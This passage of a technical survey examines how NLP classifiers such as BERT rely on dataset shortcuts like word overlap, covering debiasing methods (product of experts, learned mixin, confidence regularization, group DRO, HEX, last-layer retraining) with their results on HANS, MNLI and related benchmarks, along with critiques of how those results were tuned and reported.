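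On one part of Adversarial SQuAD, adding the penalty raised the method's score from 42.3 to 51.8, while the untreated model scored 42.5. This shows that a good setting exists, but not that anyone could have found it without the test data. On HANS, Clark and colleagues got 69.2% with simple reweighting, which has no such setting, compared with 66.2% for the tuned method and 62.4% for the baseline.

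An alternative is to tune on data like the training data, which is fair but tends to rule out the remedy. In the focal loss experiments with early stopping, γ = 5 was best on HANS but lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.8% to 82.7%, so tuning on MNLI would have selected the ordinary loss. Rajič and colleagues suggest validating instead on hard MNLI examples, those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but in their own results accuracy on these also fell, from 76.1% to 74.4%. They acknowledge that they chose γ on HANS.

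Anyone who has HANS examples for tuning could also train on them. When Rajič and colleagues added 1,000 HANS examples to the MNLI training data, ordinary BERT-base's HANS score rose from 52.2% to 94.2%. Even a small sample evidently contains a lot of information about the test. A better approach is to tune on one challenge set and report results on another that targets a different shortcut or uses different sentence types.

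### Not every OOD set detects shortcuts

A naturally collected OOD dataset avoids the templates of HANS, but a high score on it may have little to do with avoiding shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* with ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, where a system has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Five were among the most downloaded models of this kind.

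The researchers ranked the models by accuracy on each of five out-of-distribution datasets and by reliance on five known shortcuts. One shortcut is to choose an answer close to words from the question. Another is to choose the first name in the passage that fits the question type, such as the first person for a "who" question. For each shortcut, they split the SQuAD validation data into questions where it gives the right answer and questions where it doesn't, then measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

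They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They also trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop after training on it (%) |
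|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

A τ of 0.81 means that the two rankings agree on about 90% of model pairs. At 0.09, they agree on about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. T5-large, which scored best on NaturalQuestions, had an average shortcut drop of 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the model least reliant on shortcuts.

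Models trained on the OOD datasets also relied on the same shortcuts, so a model can score well on an OOD dataset by using the shortcuts that the dataset is supposed to expose. A dataset that is useful for evaluation may also be a poor choice for training, as with TriviaQA, which agreed best with the shortcut ranking but produced one of the models most reliant on shortcuts.

With only ten models, two unrelated rankings would often give τ values as far from zero as 0.25, and the gap between 0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.70 for ordinary SQuAD accuracy could easily be chance. The high values may also partly reflect general quality, since better models tend to do well on everything. The contrast between TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions is much harder to dismiss, though it covers only one task and only known shortcuts.

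### Checks for a credible claim

A claim that a remedy reduces reliance on artifacts is much easier to believe if it passes these checks:

- The remedy and the baseline use the same code, length of training and stopping rule. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) is a good model: its authors reimplemented every method in one codebase and trained each with five seeds. Some of the methods did not converge in certain settings, which copied scores would have hidden.
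- The baseline is strong by current standards. For BERT-base on HANS, a baseline near 54% leaves room for gains that better ordinary training might provide.
- There are enough runs for the size of the gain, and the paper reports their spread. The best run is not a substitute for the average.
- No one used the final test to choose settings or stopping points. If someone did, the baseline had the same number of attempts.
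- Accuracy on both halves of the challenge set is available. With γ = 10, focal loss raised BERT-base from 52.2% to 56.2% on HANS, but accuracy on the entailed half collapsed from over 99% to about 20%. The model had simply started to answer "non-entailment" most of the time.
- The gain also appears on at least one other OOD set, and there is separate evidence that this set detects the shortcut in question.

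## Training against a model of the bias

Much of the work on explicit debiasing follows one recipe. Researchers first train a bias-only model, which predicts labels from the shortcut. They then train the main model so that it gains little from examples the bias-only model already gets right. At test time, they use only the main model.

For HANS, Clark and colleagues built the bias-only model from five measurements of overlap. The first two record whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and whether it contains them as an unbroken run. The third is the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. The last two use word vectors to measure how far apart the words of the two sentences are in meaning. A linear classifier on these features cannot detect who did what to whom. It only separates entailment from non-entailment, and it splits the non-entailment probability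 equally between neutral and contradiction.

### Reweighting and product of experts

Let b_k be the probability that the bias-only model gives to label k, p_k the probability from the main model, and y the correct label. The ordinary loss is −log(p_y). Example reweighting multiplies it by the probability that the bias-only model gave to the wrong labels:

loss = −(1 − b_y) × log(p_y)

Product of experts instead combines the two models' predictions during training:

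q = softmax(log p + log b), so that q_k = p_k b_k / Σ_j p_j b_j

loss = −log(q_y)

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The bias-only model stays fixed while the main model trains.

Suppose the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and the bias-only model gives 0.90 to entailment and 0.05 to each other label. The main model is untrained and gives each label one third, so the combined prediction q equals the bias-only prediction. The gradient on the correct label's score, which determines how strongly the example raises that score, has size 1 − q_y. This is 0.10 if entailment is correct and 0.95 if contradiction is correct, compared with 0.67 in both cases under the ordinary loss.

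| Gradient on the correct label | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Example reweighting | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Product of experts | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Both methods make the counterexample count 9.5 times as much as the other example, but they treat the wrong labels differently. On the counterexample, product of experts lowers the score for entailment, the shortcut's answer, with a gradient of 0.90 and the score for neutral with a gradient of only 0.05. Reweighting lowers both with a gradient of 0.32.

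The numbers in this example are close to those of MNLI, which has 2,158 entailed pairs with full overlap and 261 counterexamples. A bias-only model that used only full overlap would predict entailment with a probability of about 0.89. Under the ordinary loss, the entailed pairs raise the entailment score with a total gradient of about 1,439 (2,158 × 0.67), and the counterexamples lower it by only 87 (261 × 0.33), so the model learns the shortcut. With product of experts, the totals are 216 upwards (2,158 × 0.10) and 235 downwards (261 × 0.90). These nearly cancel, so the main model gains little from associating overlap with entailment.

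He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the same loss by a different route. They add the bias-only model's scores s to the main model's scores f before the softmax, and train the main model to supply whatever the sum still lacks:

loss = −log(softmax(s + f)_y)

Adding scores multiplies probabilities, so residual fitting is product of experts under another name. Writing out the loss shows what it adds to ordinary training:

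loss = −log(p_y) + log(Σ_k b_k p_k) − log(b_y)

The last term does not depend on the main model. The middle term penalizes the main model for agreeing with the bias-only model. If the bias-only model assigns all its probability to the correct label, the penalty cancels the ordinary gradient, and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the bias-only model assigns equal probability to every label, the main model trains as usual.

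### The learned mixin

Multiplying the two predictions is correct if, for a given label, the shortcut features are independent of everything else in the example. If they are not, the main model may be able to predict and compensate for the bias-only model's errors.

Clark and colleagues tested this by adding artificial tokens to MNLI. A token at the start of the hypothesis usually revealed the label, and a second one at the end showed whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model saw only the first. When the first token was random, an unbiased model would give the label indicated by that token an average probability of 33%. The model trained with product of experts gave it 22.5%, so it had learned to treat the token as evidence against that label.

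Their learned mixin lets the main model decide how much weight the bias-only model gets on each example:

q = softmax(log p + g(x) × log b), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h))

Here h is the main model's last internal vector for the example x, and w is a vector that training adjusts. The formula keeps g positive. The method is product of experts when g = 1, and the bias-only model has no effect when g = 0. In the test with two tokens, g fell to 0.00 where the first token was unreliable and averaged 1.91 elsewhere. Accuracy without the bias was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts and 63.2% for ordinary training.

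The weakness of the learned mixin is that training can push g towards zero everywhere, which leaves the main model free to learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues therefore add an entropy term to the loss:

penalty = c × H(softmax(g(x) × log b)), with H(z) = −Σ_k z_k log(z_k)

Entropy H is highest when all labels are equally likely, which happens when g = 0, so the penalty pushes g up. On one part of Adversarial SQuAD, the average g was 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it. The constant c had to be chosen on the test sets.

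The artificial tokens also revealed a weakness of reweighting. In another version, the token ruled out one label but didn't distinguish between the other two. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. Reweighting reached 70.4%, barely above the 68.1% for ordinary training, while product of experts reached 77.3%.

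### Confidence regularization

A different approach is to keep every example at full weight but teach the model to be less sure of the biased ones. In *Mind the Trade-off*, this starts with a teacher, an ordinary fine-tuned model with the same architecture as the main one. If the teacher gives label k the probability t_k, the main model trains towards the softened target

target_k = t_k^(1 − b_y) / Σ_j t_j^(1 − b_y)

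loss = −Σ_k target_k × log(p_k)

Suppose the teacher gives 0.98 to the correct label and 0.01 to each of the others. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.90, the target becomes 0.44/0.28/0.28. If the bias-only model gives it 0.05, the target stays at about 0.97/0.01/0.01. The main model still learns the right answer on biased examples, but with less confidence. Unlike the learned mixin, the method has no additional setting to tune.

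The method depends on the teacher. If the teacher, an ordinary model, follows the shortcut on a counterexample, its wrong answer will pass to the main model almost unchanged because b_y will be low there.

### Gains on HANS and losses on MNLI

The table gives published results for BERT-base trained on MNLI. The changes on MNLI are measured on the matched development set, except the −1.6, which comes from the test set.

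| Method | HANS, ordinary (%) | HANS, debiased (%) | Change on MNLI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (Clark and colleagues) | 62.4 | 69.2 | −0.7 |
| Product of experts (Clark and colleagues) | 62.4 | 67.9 | −1.3 |
| Learned mixin, no penalty (Clark and colleagues) | 62.4 | 64.0 | about 0 |
| Learned mixin, with penalty (Clark and colleagues) | 62.4 | 66.2 | −0.3 |
| Learned mixin, with penalty (*Mind the Trade-off*) | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 64.9 ± 2.4 | about 0 |
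| Product of experts (*Mind the Trade-off*) | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 69.2 ± 2.6 | −1.6 |
| Confidence regularization (*Mind the Trade-off*) | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Product of experts (*UNMASK*) | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 63.8 ± 4.1 | −0.9 |

*Mind the Trade-off* averages five runs and *UNMASK* averages three, and both give standard deviations after the ± sign. Clark and colleagues don't report the spread across runs, but they noticed that it was high and suspected that the more complex methods increased it. The simplest method did best in their experiments.

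The two largest gains in *Mind the Trade-off*, about 8 points in its results table but 7 in its text, are too big to be chance given five runs and these spreads. Still, none of the debiased models in the table clearly beats the 69% that Bhargava and colleagues got from ordinary fine-tuning with one of their trainers.

In-distribution losses were small when the target was word overlap but could be larger for other biases. When *Mind the Trade-off* used a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model, the learned mixin lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.3% to 80.5% and raised accuracy on the hard MNLI items from 76.8% to 79.2%. Product of experts did better on both, with 83.5% on MNLI and 79.8% on the hard items. Confidence regularization gained the least on the hard items (78.3%) but lost nothing on MNLI (84.6%).

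He et al. report HANS results as F1 scores for each label, so their results do not fit in the table above. F1 combines the share of a label's items that a model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that label. A model that always answers "entailment" on HANS has an F1 of 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. Each HANS cell below gives the entailment score, then the non-entailment score.

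| BERT-base | MNLI accuracy (%) | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 |
| Residual fitting, overlap features | 81.7 | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 |
| Residual fitting, hypothesis only | 84.3 | 84.7 / 79.8 | 69.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 40.8 |
| Deleting examples, overlap features | 51.7 | 10.0 / 66.0 | 4.7 / 66.3 | 9.1 / 67.3 |

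Residual fitting with overlap features improved results for both labels on all three heuristics but lowered the MNLI score by 2.8 points. The last row shows a cruder alternative, which deletes every training example that the bias-only model gets right. The model trained on the remaining examples lost almost 33 points on MNLI and answered "non-entailment" to nearly everything on HANS. Most of the ordinary overlap examples were gone, so it learned the opposite shortcut.

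Removing overlap bias does not easily explain the scores in the hypothesis-only row. That row's bias-only model was not given the premise, so it could not represent overlap, yet residual fitting with it gave the best scores on the lexical overlap items. Longer training is one possible reason. He and colleagues trained the debiased BERT models for eight epochs and the ordinary one for four, and Bandel and colleagues later showed that longer ordinary training alone can greatly reduce reliance on overlap.

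The gains also carried over poorly when He et al. tested on MNLI items with added phrases such as "false is not true", which introduce a misleading negation. Ordinary BERT had an F1 of 2.4 for entailment on these items. Residual fitting raised it only to 4.3 with the hand-built features, even though these include negation words, and to 17.9 with a bias-only model that uses all the words but ignores their order.

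### Do these methods waste useful examples?

An example that a shortcut can solve may still teach the task. "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer", and a model that learns nothing from such pairs has less useful training data. Clark and colleagues raised this objection to their own methods. They would have preferred the main model to solve these examples without the shortcut, but they expected that to require finer control over how a model reaches its answers.

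*Mind the Trade-off* traced a product-of-experts model's drop in in-distribution accuracy largely to the easy examples it had discounted. The main model learned less from these examples because the bias-only model already predicted them well, so it did worse on them when used alone. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the accuracy on MNLI but also brought back the poor performance on HANS.

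How much training data a method discards depends on the dataset. The bias-only model for word overlap gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 12% of MNLI training examples. On Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, it does so on 53%. Reweighting would give each of these examples less than a fifth of its normal weight, so more than half of the Quora data would contribute little to training.

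The losses are correspondingly larger there. Product of experts lowered accuracy on Quora duplicates from 88.4% to 80.8%. On the high-overlap question pairs of PAWS, it raised accuracy on non-duplicates from 9.8% to 49.9% but lowered accuracy on duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%. With confidence regularization, accuracy on duplicates fell only to 91.0%, but accuracy on non-duplicates rose only to 19.8%. Confidence regularization avoids the trade-off on MNLI but not on a dataset where the shortcut usually works.

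The results also depend on the choice of bias-only model, which ideally uses only the shortcut. He and colleagues' model that ignores word order reached 66.1% on MNLI, and some of that accuracy must reflect real information about meaning. Discounting what it can predict lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by 2.4 points. The drop was almost 16 points for an older, weaker network that compares words directly but also ignores their order, since it could learn little beyond what the bias-only model could already predict.

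Another reply is to discount the biased examples at first and restore them gradually. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, flatten the bias-only predictions as training proceeds:

b_k becomes b_k^α / Σ_j b_j^α, with α falling steadily from 1 to a minimum a

At α = 1, the discount is at full strength. If α fell to 0, the bias-only model would give every label the same probability, and training would end with the ordinary loss. Utama and colleagues lower α during training, which they call annealing, and warn that the model can relearn the shortcut unless α stays close to 1.

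Their results on question pairs confirm that annealing shifts the trade-off but does not remove it. When they applied product of experts without specifying the bias, the F1 score on Quora duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4, while the score on PAWS non-duplicates rose from 17.6 to 69.4. With annealing, the Quora score fell only to 80.7, but the PAWS score rose only to 59.8.

### Biases that nobody has named

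All of these methods need a bias-only model, and building one normally requires knowing the shortcut. Utama and colleagues instead used a weak learner, a model too poorly trained to have learned much except shortcuts.

They first checked that models learn shortcuts early in training. They added a digit, which usually encoded the correct label, to 30% of the MNLI examples. Early in fine-tuning, BERT-base scored 100% on test items where the digit was right and almost 0% where it was wrong. It learned to use the sentences themselves only later.

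An early copy of the main model can therefore serve as the bias-only model, but only if its predictions are confident enough. After one pass over 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a probability of only about 0.4, so it would hardly discount anything. A copy trained for three passes over 2,000 examples relied confidently on the shortcut. Utama and colleagues train such a weak learner on a small random sample, have it predict the labels of the remaining training examples, and use these predictions in any of the methods above.

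| HANS accuracy (%), BERT-base at 61.5 | Known bias | Weak learner | Weak learner, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.1 |

The weak learner did about as well as a hand-built model of word overlap. The differences within each row are at most 2 points, too small to rank the versions, and the known-bias results come from earlier papers. The weak learner also discounts all easy examples, including those that are easy for legitimate reasons. This strengthens the objection about wasted data and is why Utama and colleagues introduced annealing.

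In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) derive the bias model from the main model's shallow representations and train both at once, so they don't need a separate first stage. They report significantly better results than other debiasing methods on two of three tasks.

Just Train Twice is simpler still. It trains an ordinary model, finds the training examples that this model gets wrong, gives them extra weight, and trains again. It needs no description of the shortcut, but it assumes that the examples the first model gets wrong are mostly counterexamples to it, and they may also be mislabelled or difficult. The method also needs enough mistakes. *UNMASK* left it out of its experiments on toxic comments because BERT got only about 3% of the examples wrong.

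### Group DRO

If researchers know which training examples contain the shortcut, they can divide the data into groups and protect the worst-served group directly. For a shortcut such as negation in NLI, this gives six groups: each of the three labels, with and without negation. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, then replaces the average loss with the highest group loss:

minimize over the main model: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

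A group's size no longer affects how much it counts in training. The 261 overlap counterexamples in MNLI would count as much as the 2,158 entailed pairs, and an easy group would count again as soon as it became the group with the highest loss. This partly answers the objection about discounting. A new risk is that a large model can memorize a group as small as 261 examples, bringing the group's training loss close to zero without learning a better rule.

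The closest test in *UNMASK* is of SCER, which adds a constraint on the model's internal representations to a worst-group loss. On MNLI, the groups were based on negation. BERT-base was least accurate on neutral items with negation, and SCER raised accuracy in the worst group from 62.1% with ordinary training to 73.9%, averaged over three seeds. That group has only 87 test items, so a single item changes its accuracy by more than a percentage point. Product of experts reached 71.3% and Just Train Twice 62.5%.

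The main practical obstacle is getting the group labels, because somebody has to choose the features and check every training example for them.

### Finding the shortcuts automatically

*UNMASK*, from August 2026, automates this step. It shows GPT-4o small batches of training examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any example. One program checks whether more than half of the words in the shorter sentence also occur in the other. The method then runs every program on 5,000 MNLI training examples, keeps the patterns that predict a label, and confirms the association on held-out data. From 625 candidates, it selected ten, including three versions of word overlap and several forms of negation.

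The next step tests whether the trained classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier then becomes less confident in the label the pattern predicts, it was relying on the pattern. Removing the overlap pattern described above lowered the predicted probability of entailment by about 13 points. By this test, BERT-base relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa-base on six.

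The pattern with the strongest statistical association with its label was the only one that neither model appeared to use. The paper treats this as evidence that a strong association does not guarantee a shortcut. The principle is sound, but this example is weak support for it because only 27 edited pairs were available. The average effect was 7.4 points, as large as for some of the patterns that passed the test, and by the paper's calculation the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

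The confirmed patterns then serve as features for a bias-only model or as group labels. "Balanced product of experts" also reweights examples to make each pattern less predictive of the label. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS by heuristic, then accuracy on all of HANS, with three seeds per method.

| Model and method | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
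|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 1.7 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 | 63.8 ± 4.1 |
| BERT-base, balanced product of experts | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 34.7 ± 0.9 | 65.0 ± 4.4 |
| BERT-base, SCER | 36.0 ± 17.4 | 6.7 ± 2.3 | 21.2 ± 4.8 | 59.6 ± 2.9 |
| BERT-base, Just Train Twice | 34.2 ± 6.6 | 25.5 ± 3.6 | 34.0 ± 1.0 | 58.2 ± 2.1 |
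| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, product of experts | 88.4 ± 2.9 | 36.4 ± 5.1 | 52.0 ± 4.4 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, balanced product of experts | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 39.8 ± 6.8 | 55.2 ± 3.8 | 78.6 ± 0.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, SCER | 81.8 ± 3.4 | 27.8 ± 4.4 | 46.0 ± 5.6 | 75.3 ± 1.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, Just Train Twice | 74.3 ± 3.4 | 37.3 ± 1.9 | 40.2 ± 2.4 | 72.5 ± 0.3 |

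Product of experts raised BERT-base's overall accuracy by 11.4 points, but accuracy on the lexical overlap items varied widely across the three runs (37%, 51% and 75%). With only three runs, the 95% interval for the true overall gain is roughly 3 to 20 points, so the balanced version's 1.2-point lead is too small to show that it works better.

Even the best debiased BERT-base gets most of the subsequence and constituent items wrong, and it scores far below an ordinary RoBERTa-base. Debiasing was also incomplete in the test with edited examples, where product of experts reduced BERT's reliance on the confirmed patterns by an average of 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

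Just Train Twice scored about the same as product of experts on the non-entailed half as a whole (about 31% against 33%). Its overall score is lower because it lost more accuracy on entailed items. Since the two halves are equal in size, its accuracy on entailed items works out at about 85%, down from 99%, compared with 95% for product of experts. (The paper's text puts accuracy on entailed items above 97% for every method except one that removes features from the representation, but this doesn't match its table.) Just Train Twice also lowered RoBERTa's HANS score by 2 points, and it lowered SNLI accuracy by 4.7 points for BERT and 2.4 for RoBERTa.

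### Does it matter which bias the model represents?

*UNMASK* also compared its patterns with an alternative that takes much less computation, using the ten single words most strongly associated with a label as the bias-only features. With these words, product of experts brought BERT-base to 60.5% on HANS, compared with 63.8% for the full method. The simpler version ran with only one seed, and its score of 40% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items lies within the range of the three *UNMASK* runs. The comparison therefore can't show that the more elaborate search helps on HANS.

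A list of single words cannot represent overlap between two sentences, yet using it was followed by a gain of about 8 points on a test of overlap. Other experiments show the same pattern. The hypothesis-only model of He and colleagues had no information about overlap, and SCER used groups based on negation. In *Mind the Trade-off*, training on the teacher's predictions without any bias-only model raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, about 40% of the full method's gain.

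Each of these results has an alternative explanation, such as longer training or a lucky seed. Together they suggest that much of the improvement on HANS comes from general changes to training rather than from modelling the particular shortcut. If so, a higher HANS score is weak evidence that a bias-only model captured the right bias.

The choice of features had clearer effects in the *UNMASK* experiments on toxic comments. In the worst of the 16 groups, product of experts reached 69.3% with the single-word features and 66.0% with the *UNMASK* patterns. The *UNMASK* patterns include mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, while the ten single words are all insults. Compared with the average of three simpler sets of features, the *UNMASK* patterns made the model more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones for all eight identities. Discounting the link between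 identity and toxicity apparently reduced false alarms but also made the model miss more toxic comments.

Both versions beat ordinary training (59.0%), but retraining only the last layer on balanced groups did better, at 71.8%. Average accuracy over the 16 groups was 77.6% with product of experts and the *UNMASK* patterns, and 77.7% with ordinary training. The method spread errors more evenly across the groups but did not reduce the average error rate.

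## Removing the bias from the model's representation

Reweighting and product of experts change how much each example contributes to training, but they don't directly constrain the model's internal vectors. BERT-base represents a premise and hypothesis together as a vector of 768 numbers, and a final layer uses that vector to score each label. Debiasing could therefore change the representation, how the final layer uses it, or both.

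### How HEX works

*Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) introduced HEX for images, where the unwanted signal was texture. Two encoders process every input. The main encoder can use anything in the image, while a naive encoder counts how often pixel values occur next to each other, which captures texture but very little shape. For NLI, Zhou and Bansal used a naive encoder that combines word vectors without using word order, so it can detect a negation or high word overlap but cannot tell who visited whom.

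Let h be the output of the main encoder and g that of the naive one. A single classifier f takes both, and replacing either with zeros gives three sets of scores:

F_A = f(g, h), from both encoders

F_G = f(g, 0), from the naive encoder alone

F_P = f(0, h), from the main encoder alone

Each of these is a matrix with one row per example in the minibatch (the examples that the model processes in one training step) and one column per label. HEX then removes from F_A everything that a linear regression on F_G can predict:

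F_L = (I − F_G (F_Gᵀ F_G)⁻¹ F_Gᵀ) F_A

Here I is the identity matrix. Simply subtracting F_G from F_A would not be enough, because the difference could still be correlated with F_G.

In an invented minibatch of four examples, with scores for "entailment" only, the regression coefficient is (3×2 + 1×1 + 0×(−1) + (−2)×(−2)) / (2² + 1² + 1² + 2²) = 1.1.

| Example | Both encoders (F_A) | Naive encoder (F_G) | After projection (F_L) |
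|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | 0.2 |

Example 1 had the highest combined score, but most of that came from features the naive encoder also has. After the projection, example 3 scores highest. Training minimizes the loss on F_L, so the main encoder must contribute something the naive scores do not predict. Zhou and Bansal also add the loss on F_G, with a weight of 0.3, to keep the naive encoder's features relevant to the task. At test time, the model predicts from F_P.

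### Why HEX is hard to train

The formula uses the inverse of F_Gᵀ F_G, which does not exist if the minibatch has fewer examples than there are labels. NLI has only three labels, so any normal minibatch is large enough. Even then, if the naive encoder's scores for two labels are nearly proportional to each other across the minibatch, the matrix is nearly singular, and what the projection removes depends on tiny differences between the two columns of scores.

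The usual repair is to add a small number λ to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it, which introduces another setting to tune. Wang and colleagues derived a way to estimate λ from the data but found it slow and sensitive to noise, so they recommend larger minibatches instead. They also report that performance sometimes fluctuated dramatically during training, and that the naive encoder can end up learning noise, in which case HEX does nothing. On one image benchmark, they had to fine-tune an ordinary model first and then apply HEX only to its top classifier.

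HEX also removes any useful information the naive encoder captures. On ordinary handwritten digits, it slightly lowered accuracy because an image's texture is some evidence of which digit it shows. This is a bigger concern in NLI, where He and colleagues found that a model that ignores word order can reach 66% on MNLI.

Even so, HEX helped Zhou and Bansal's BiLSTM with more than word overlap. They also tested it on hypotheses containing words such as "no" and "never", which usually signal contradiction in MNLI. On items where that signal is wrong, HEX with the same naive encoder raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.3%, averaged over five runs.

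Their attempt to debias the individual word vectors was less successful. They trained a small network to predict the label from a word's vector and adjusted the vectors to make that network fail. The best version gained about 4 points on the contradiction-word items but lost about 2 points each on the hard overlap items and on MNLI as a whole. The failure on overlap makes sense because overlap is a relation between two sentences, not a property of any one word.

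BERT-base barely learned MNLI when trained with HEX. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that BERT's final output may contain more information about the label it will predict than about the input, which would leave little to debias. They credit this idea to Zhou and Bansal, but Zhou and Bansal's stated concern was that BERT lacks a single vector for HEX to act on.

The suggestion that there was little bias to remove does not explain the low MNLI score, because HEX should then have left BERT near its usual 84%, not at 56%. It seems more likely that the projection removed useful information along with the bias, or that training was unstable.

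### What probes find in debiased models

Michael Mendelson and Yonatan Belinkov found in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* that models which do better on HANS after debiasing encode more information about the shortcut, not less.

They used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a model's internal vector while the model stays fixed. One probe predicted whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Another predicted whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and a third predicted whether the hypothesis contains a negative word. Half of the examples for each probe had the property, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

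Accuracy is a rough measure, because a probe may succeed only after a lot of training. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression:

compression = bits needed to send the answers without the vectors / bits needed with them

Sending 1,000 balanced yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits if the receiver knows nothing about them. It takes far fewer if the receiver has the vectors and a probe that improves as the answers arrive. A compression of 4 means the answers take 250 bits. Compression is higher when the probe learns the property accurately and from few examples.

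The table gives results for BERT-base on MNLI, averaged over five seeds. Debiased focal loss reweights examples by multiplying each example's loss by (1 − b_y)^γ, where b_y is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label.

| Model | Compression for word overlap | Non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained, not fine-tuned | 1.9 | – |
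| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 38.9 ± 18.8 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 65.3 ± 4.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 53.2 ± 14.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, small bias-only model | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 75.3 ± 4.8 |

All eight debiased versions tested on MNLI had higher compression than the ordinary model. Strengthening the debiasing by increasing γ from 1 to 4 raised compression further. The pattern was less consistent on SNLI, where two methods improved HANS accuracy but slightly lowered compression for overlap.

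The paper also claims that the most successful debiasing makes the bias most accessible, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across datasets and biases, debiasing success and bias accessibility were positively correlated in six of seven cases, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.76. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none of the seven would be significant at the 5% level by itself.

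A probe can show that a vector contains information without showing that the model's final layer uses it. A model may even need information about the bias to avoid the shortcut. To see that "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", it helps to notice that the two sentences contain the same words in a different order. The researchers acknowledge that more accessible bias is not necessarily bad.

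Their result is good evidence that these methods do not work by removing the shortcut from the representation. It fits the idea that debiasing mainly changes how the final layer uses the features, but doesn't prove it. Training could update all of BERT's parameters, so the debiased models may also have learned better features.

### Retraining only the last layer

A more direct test is to keep the representation of an ordinary model and change only the final layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

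1. Train a model on the full dataset with the ordinary loss.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Retrain that layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

The last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. If some of these numbers encode word overlap and others encode who did what to whom, ordinary training can give the overlap features too much weight. Retraining the layer on balanced data reduces that weight because overlap no longer helps predict the label. For BERT-base with three labels, the layer has 2,307 parameters (768 × 3 + 3), so a small dataset may be enough to retrain it.

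The method can only work if the model has already learned the right features through ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They varied how often the background matched the bird during training, then tested the models on images with and without backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

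| Training images with a matching background | With backgrounds (%) | Backgrounds removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The model in the last row was trained without any birds on the wrong background and relied heavily on backgrounds, yet it recognized birds almost as well as the other models once the backgrounds were removed. These models had been pretrained on a large image collection, which probably supplied some of the features for recognizing birds.

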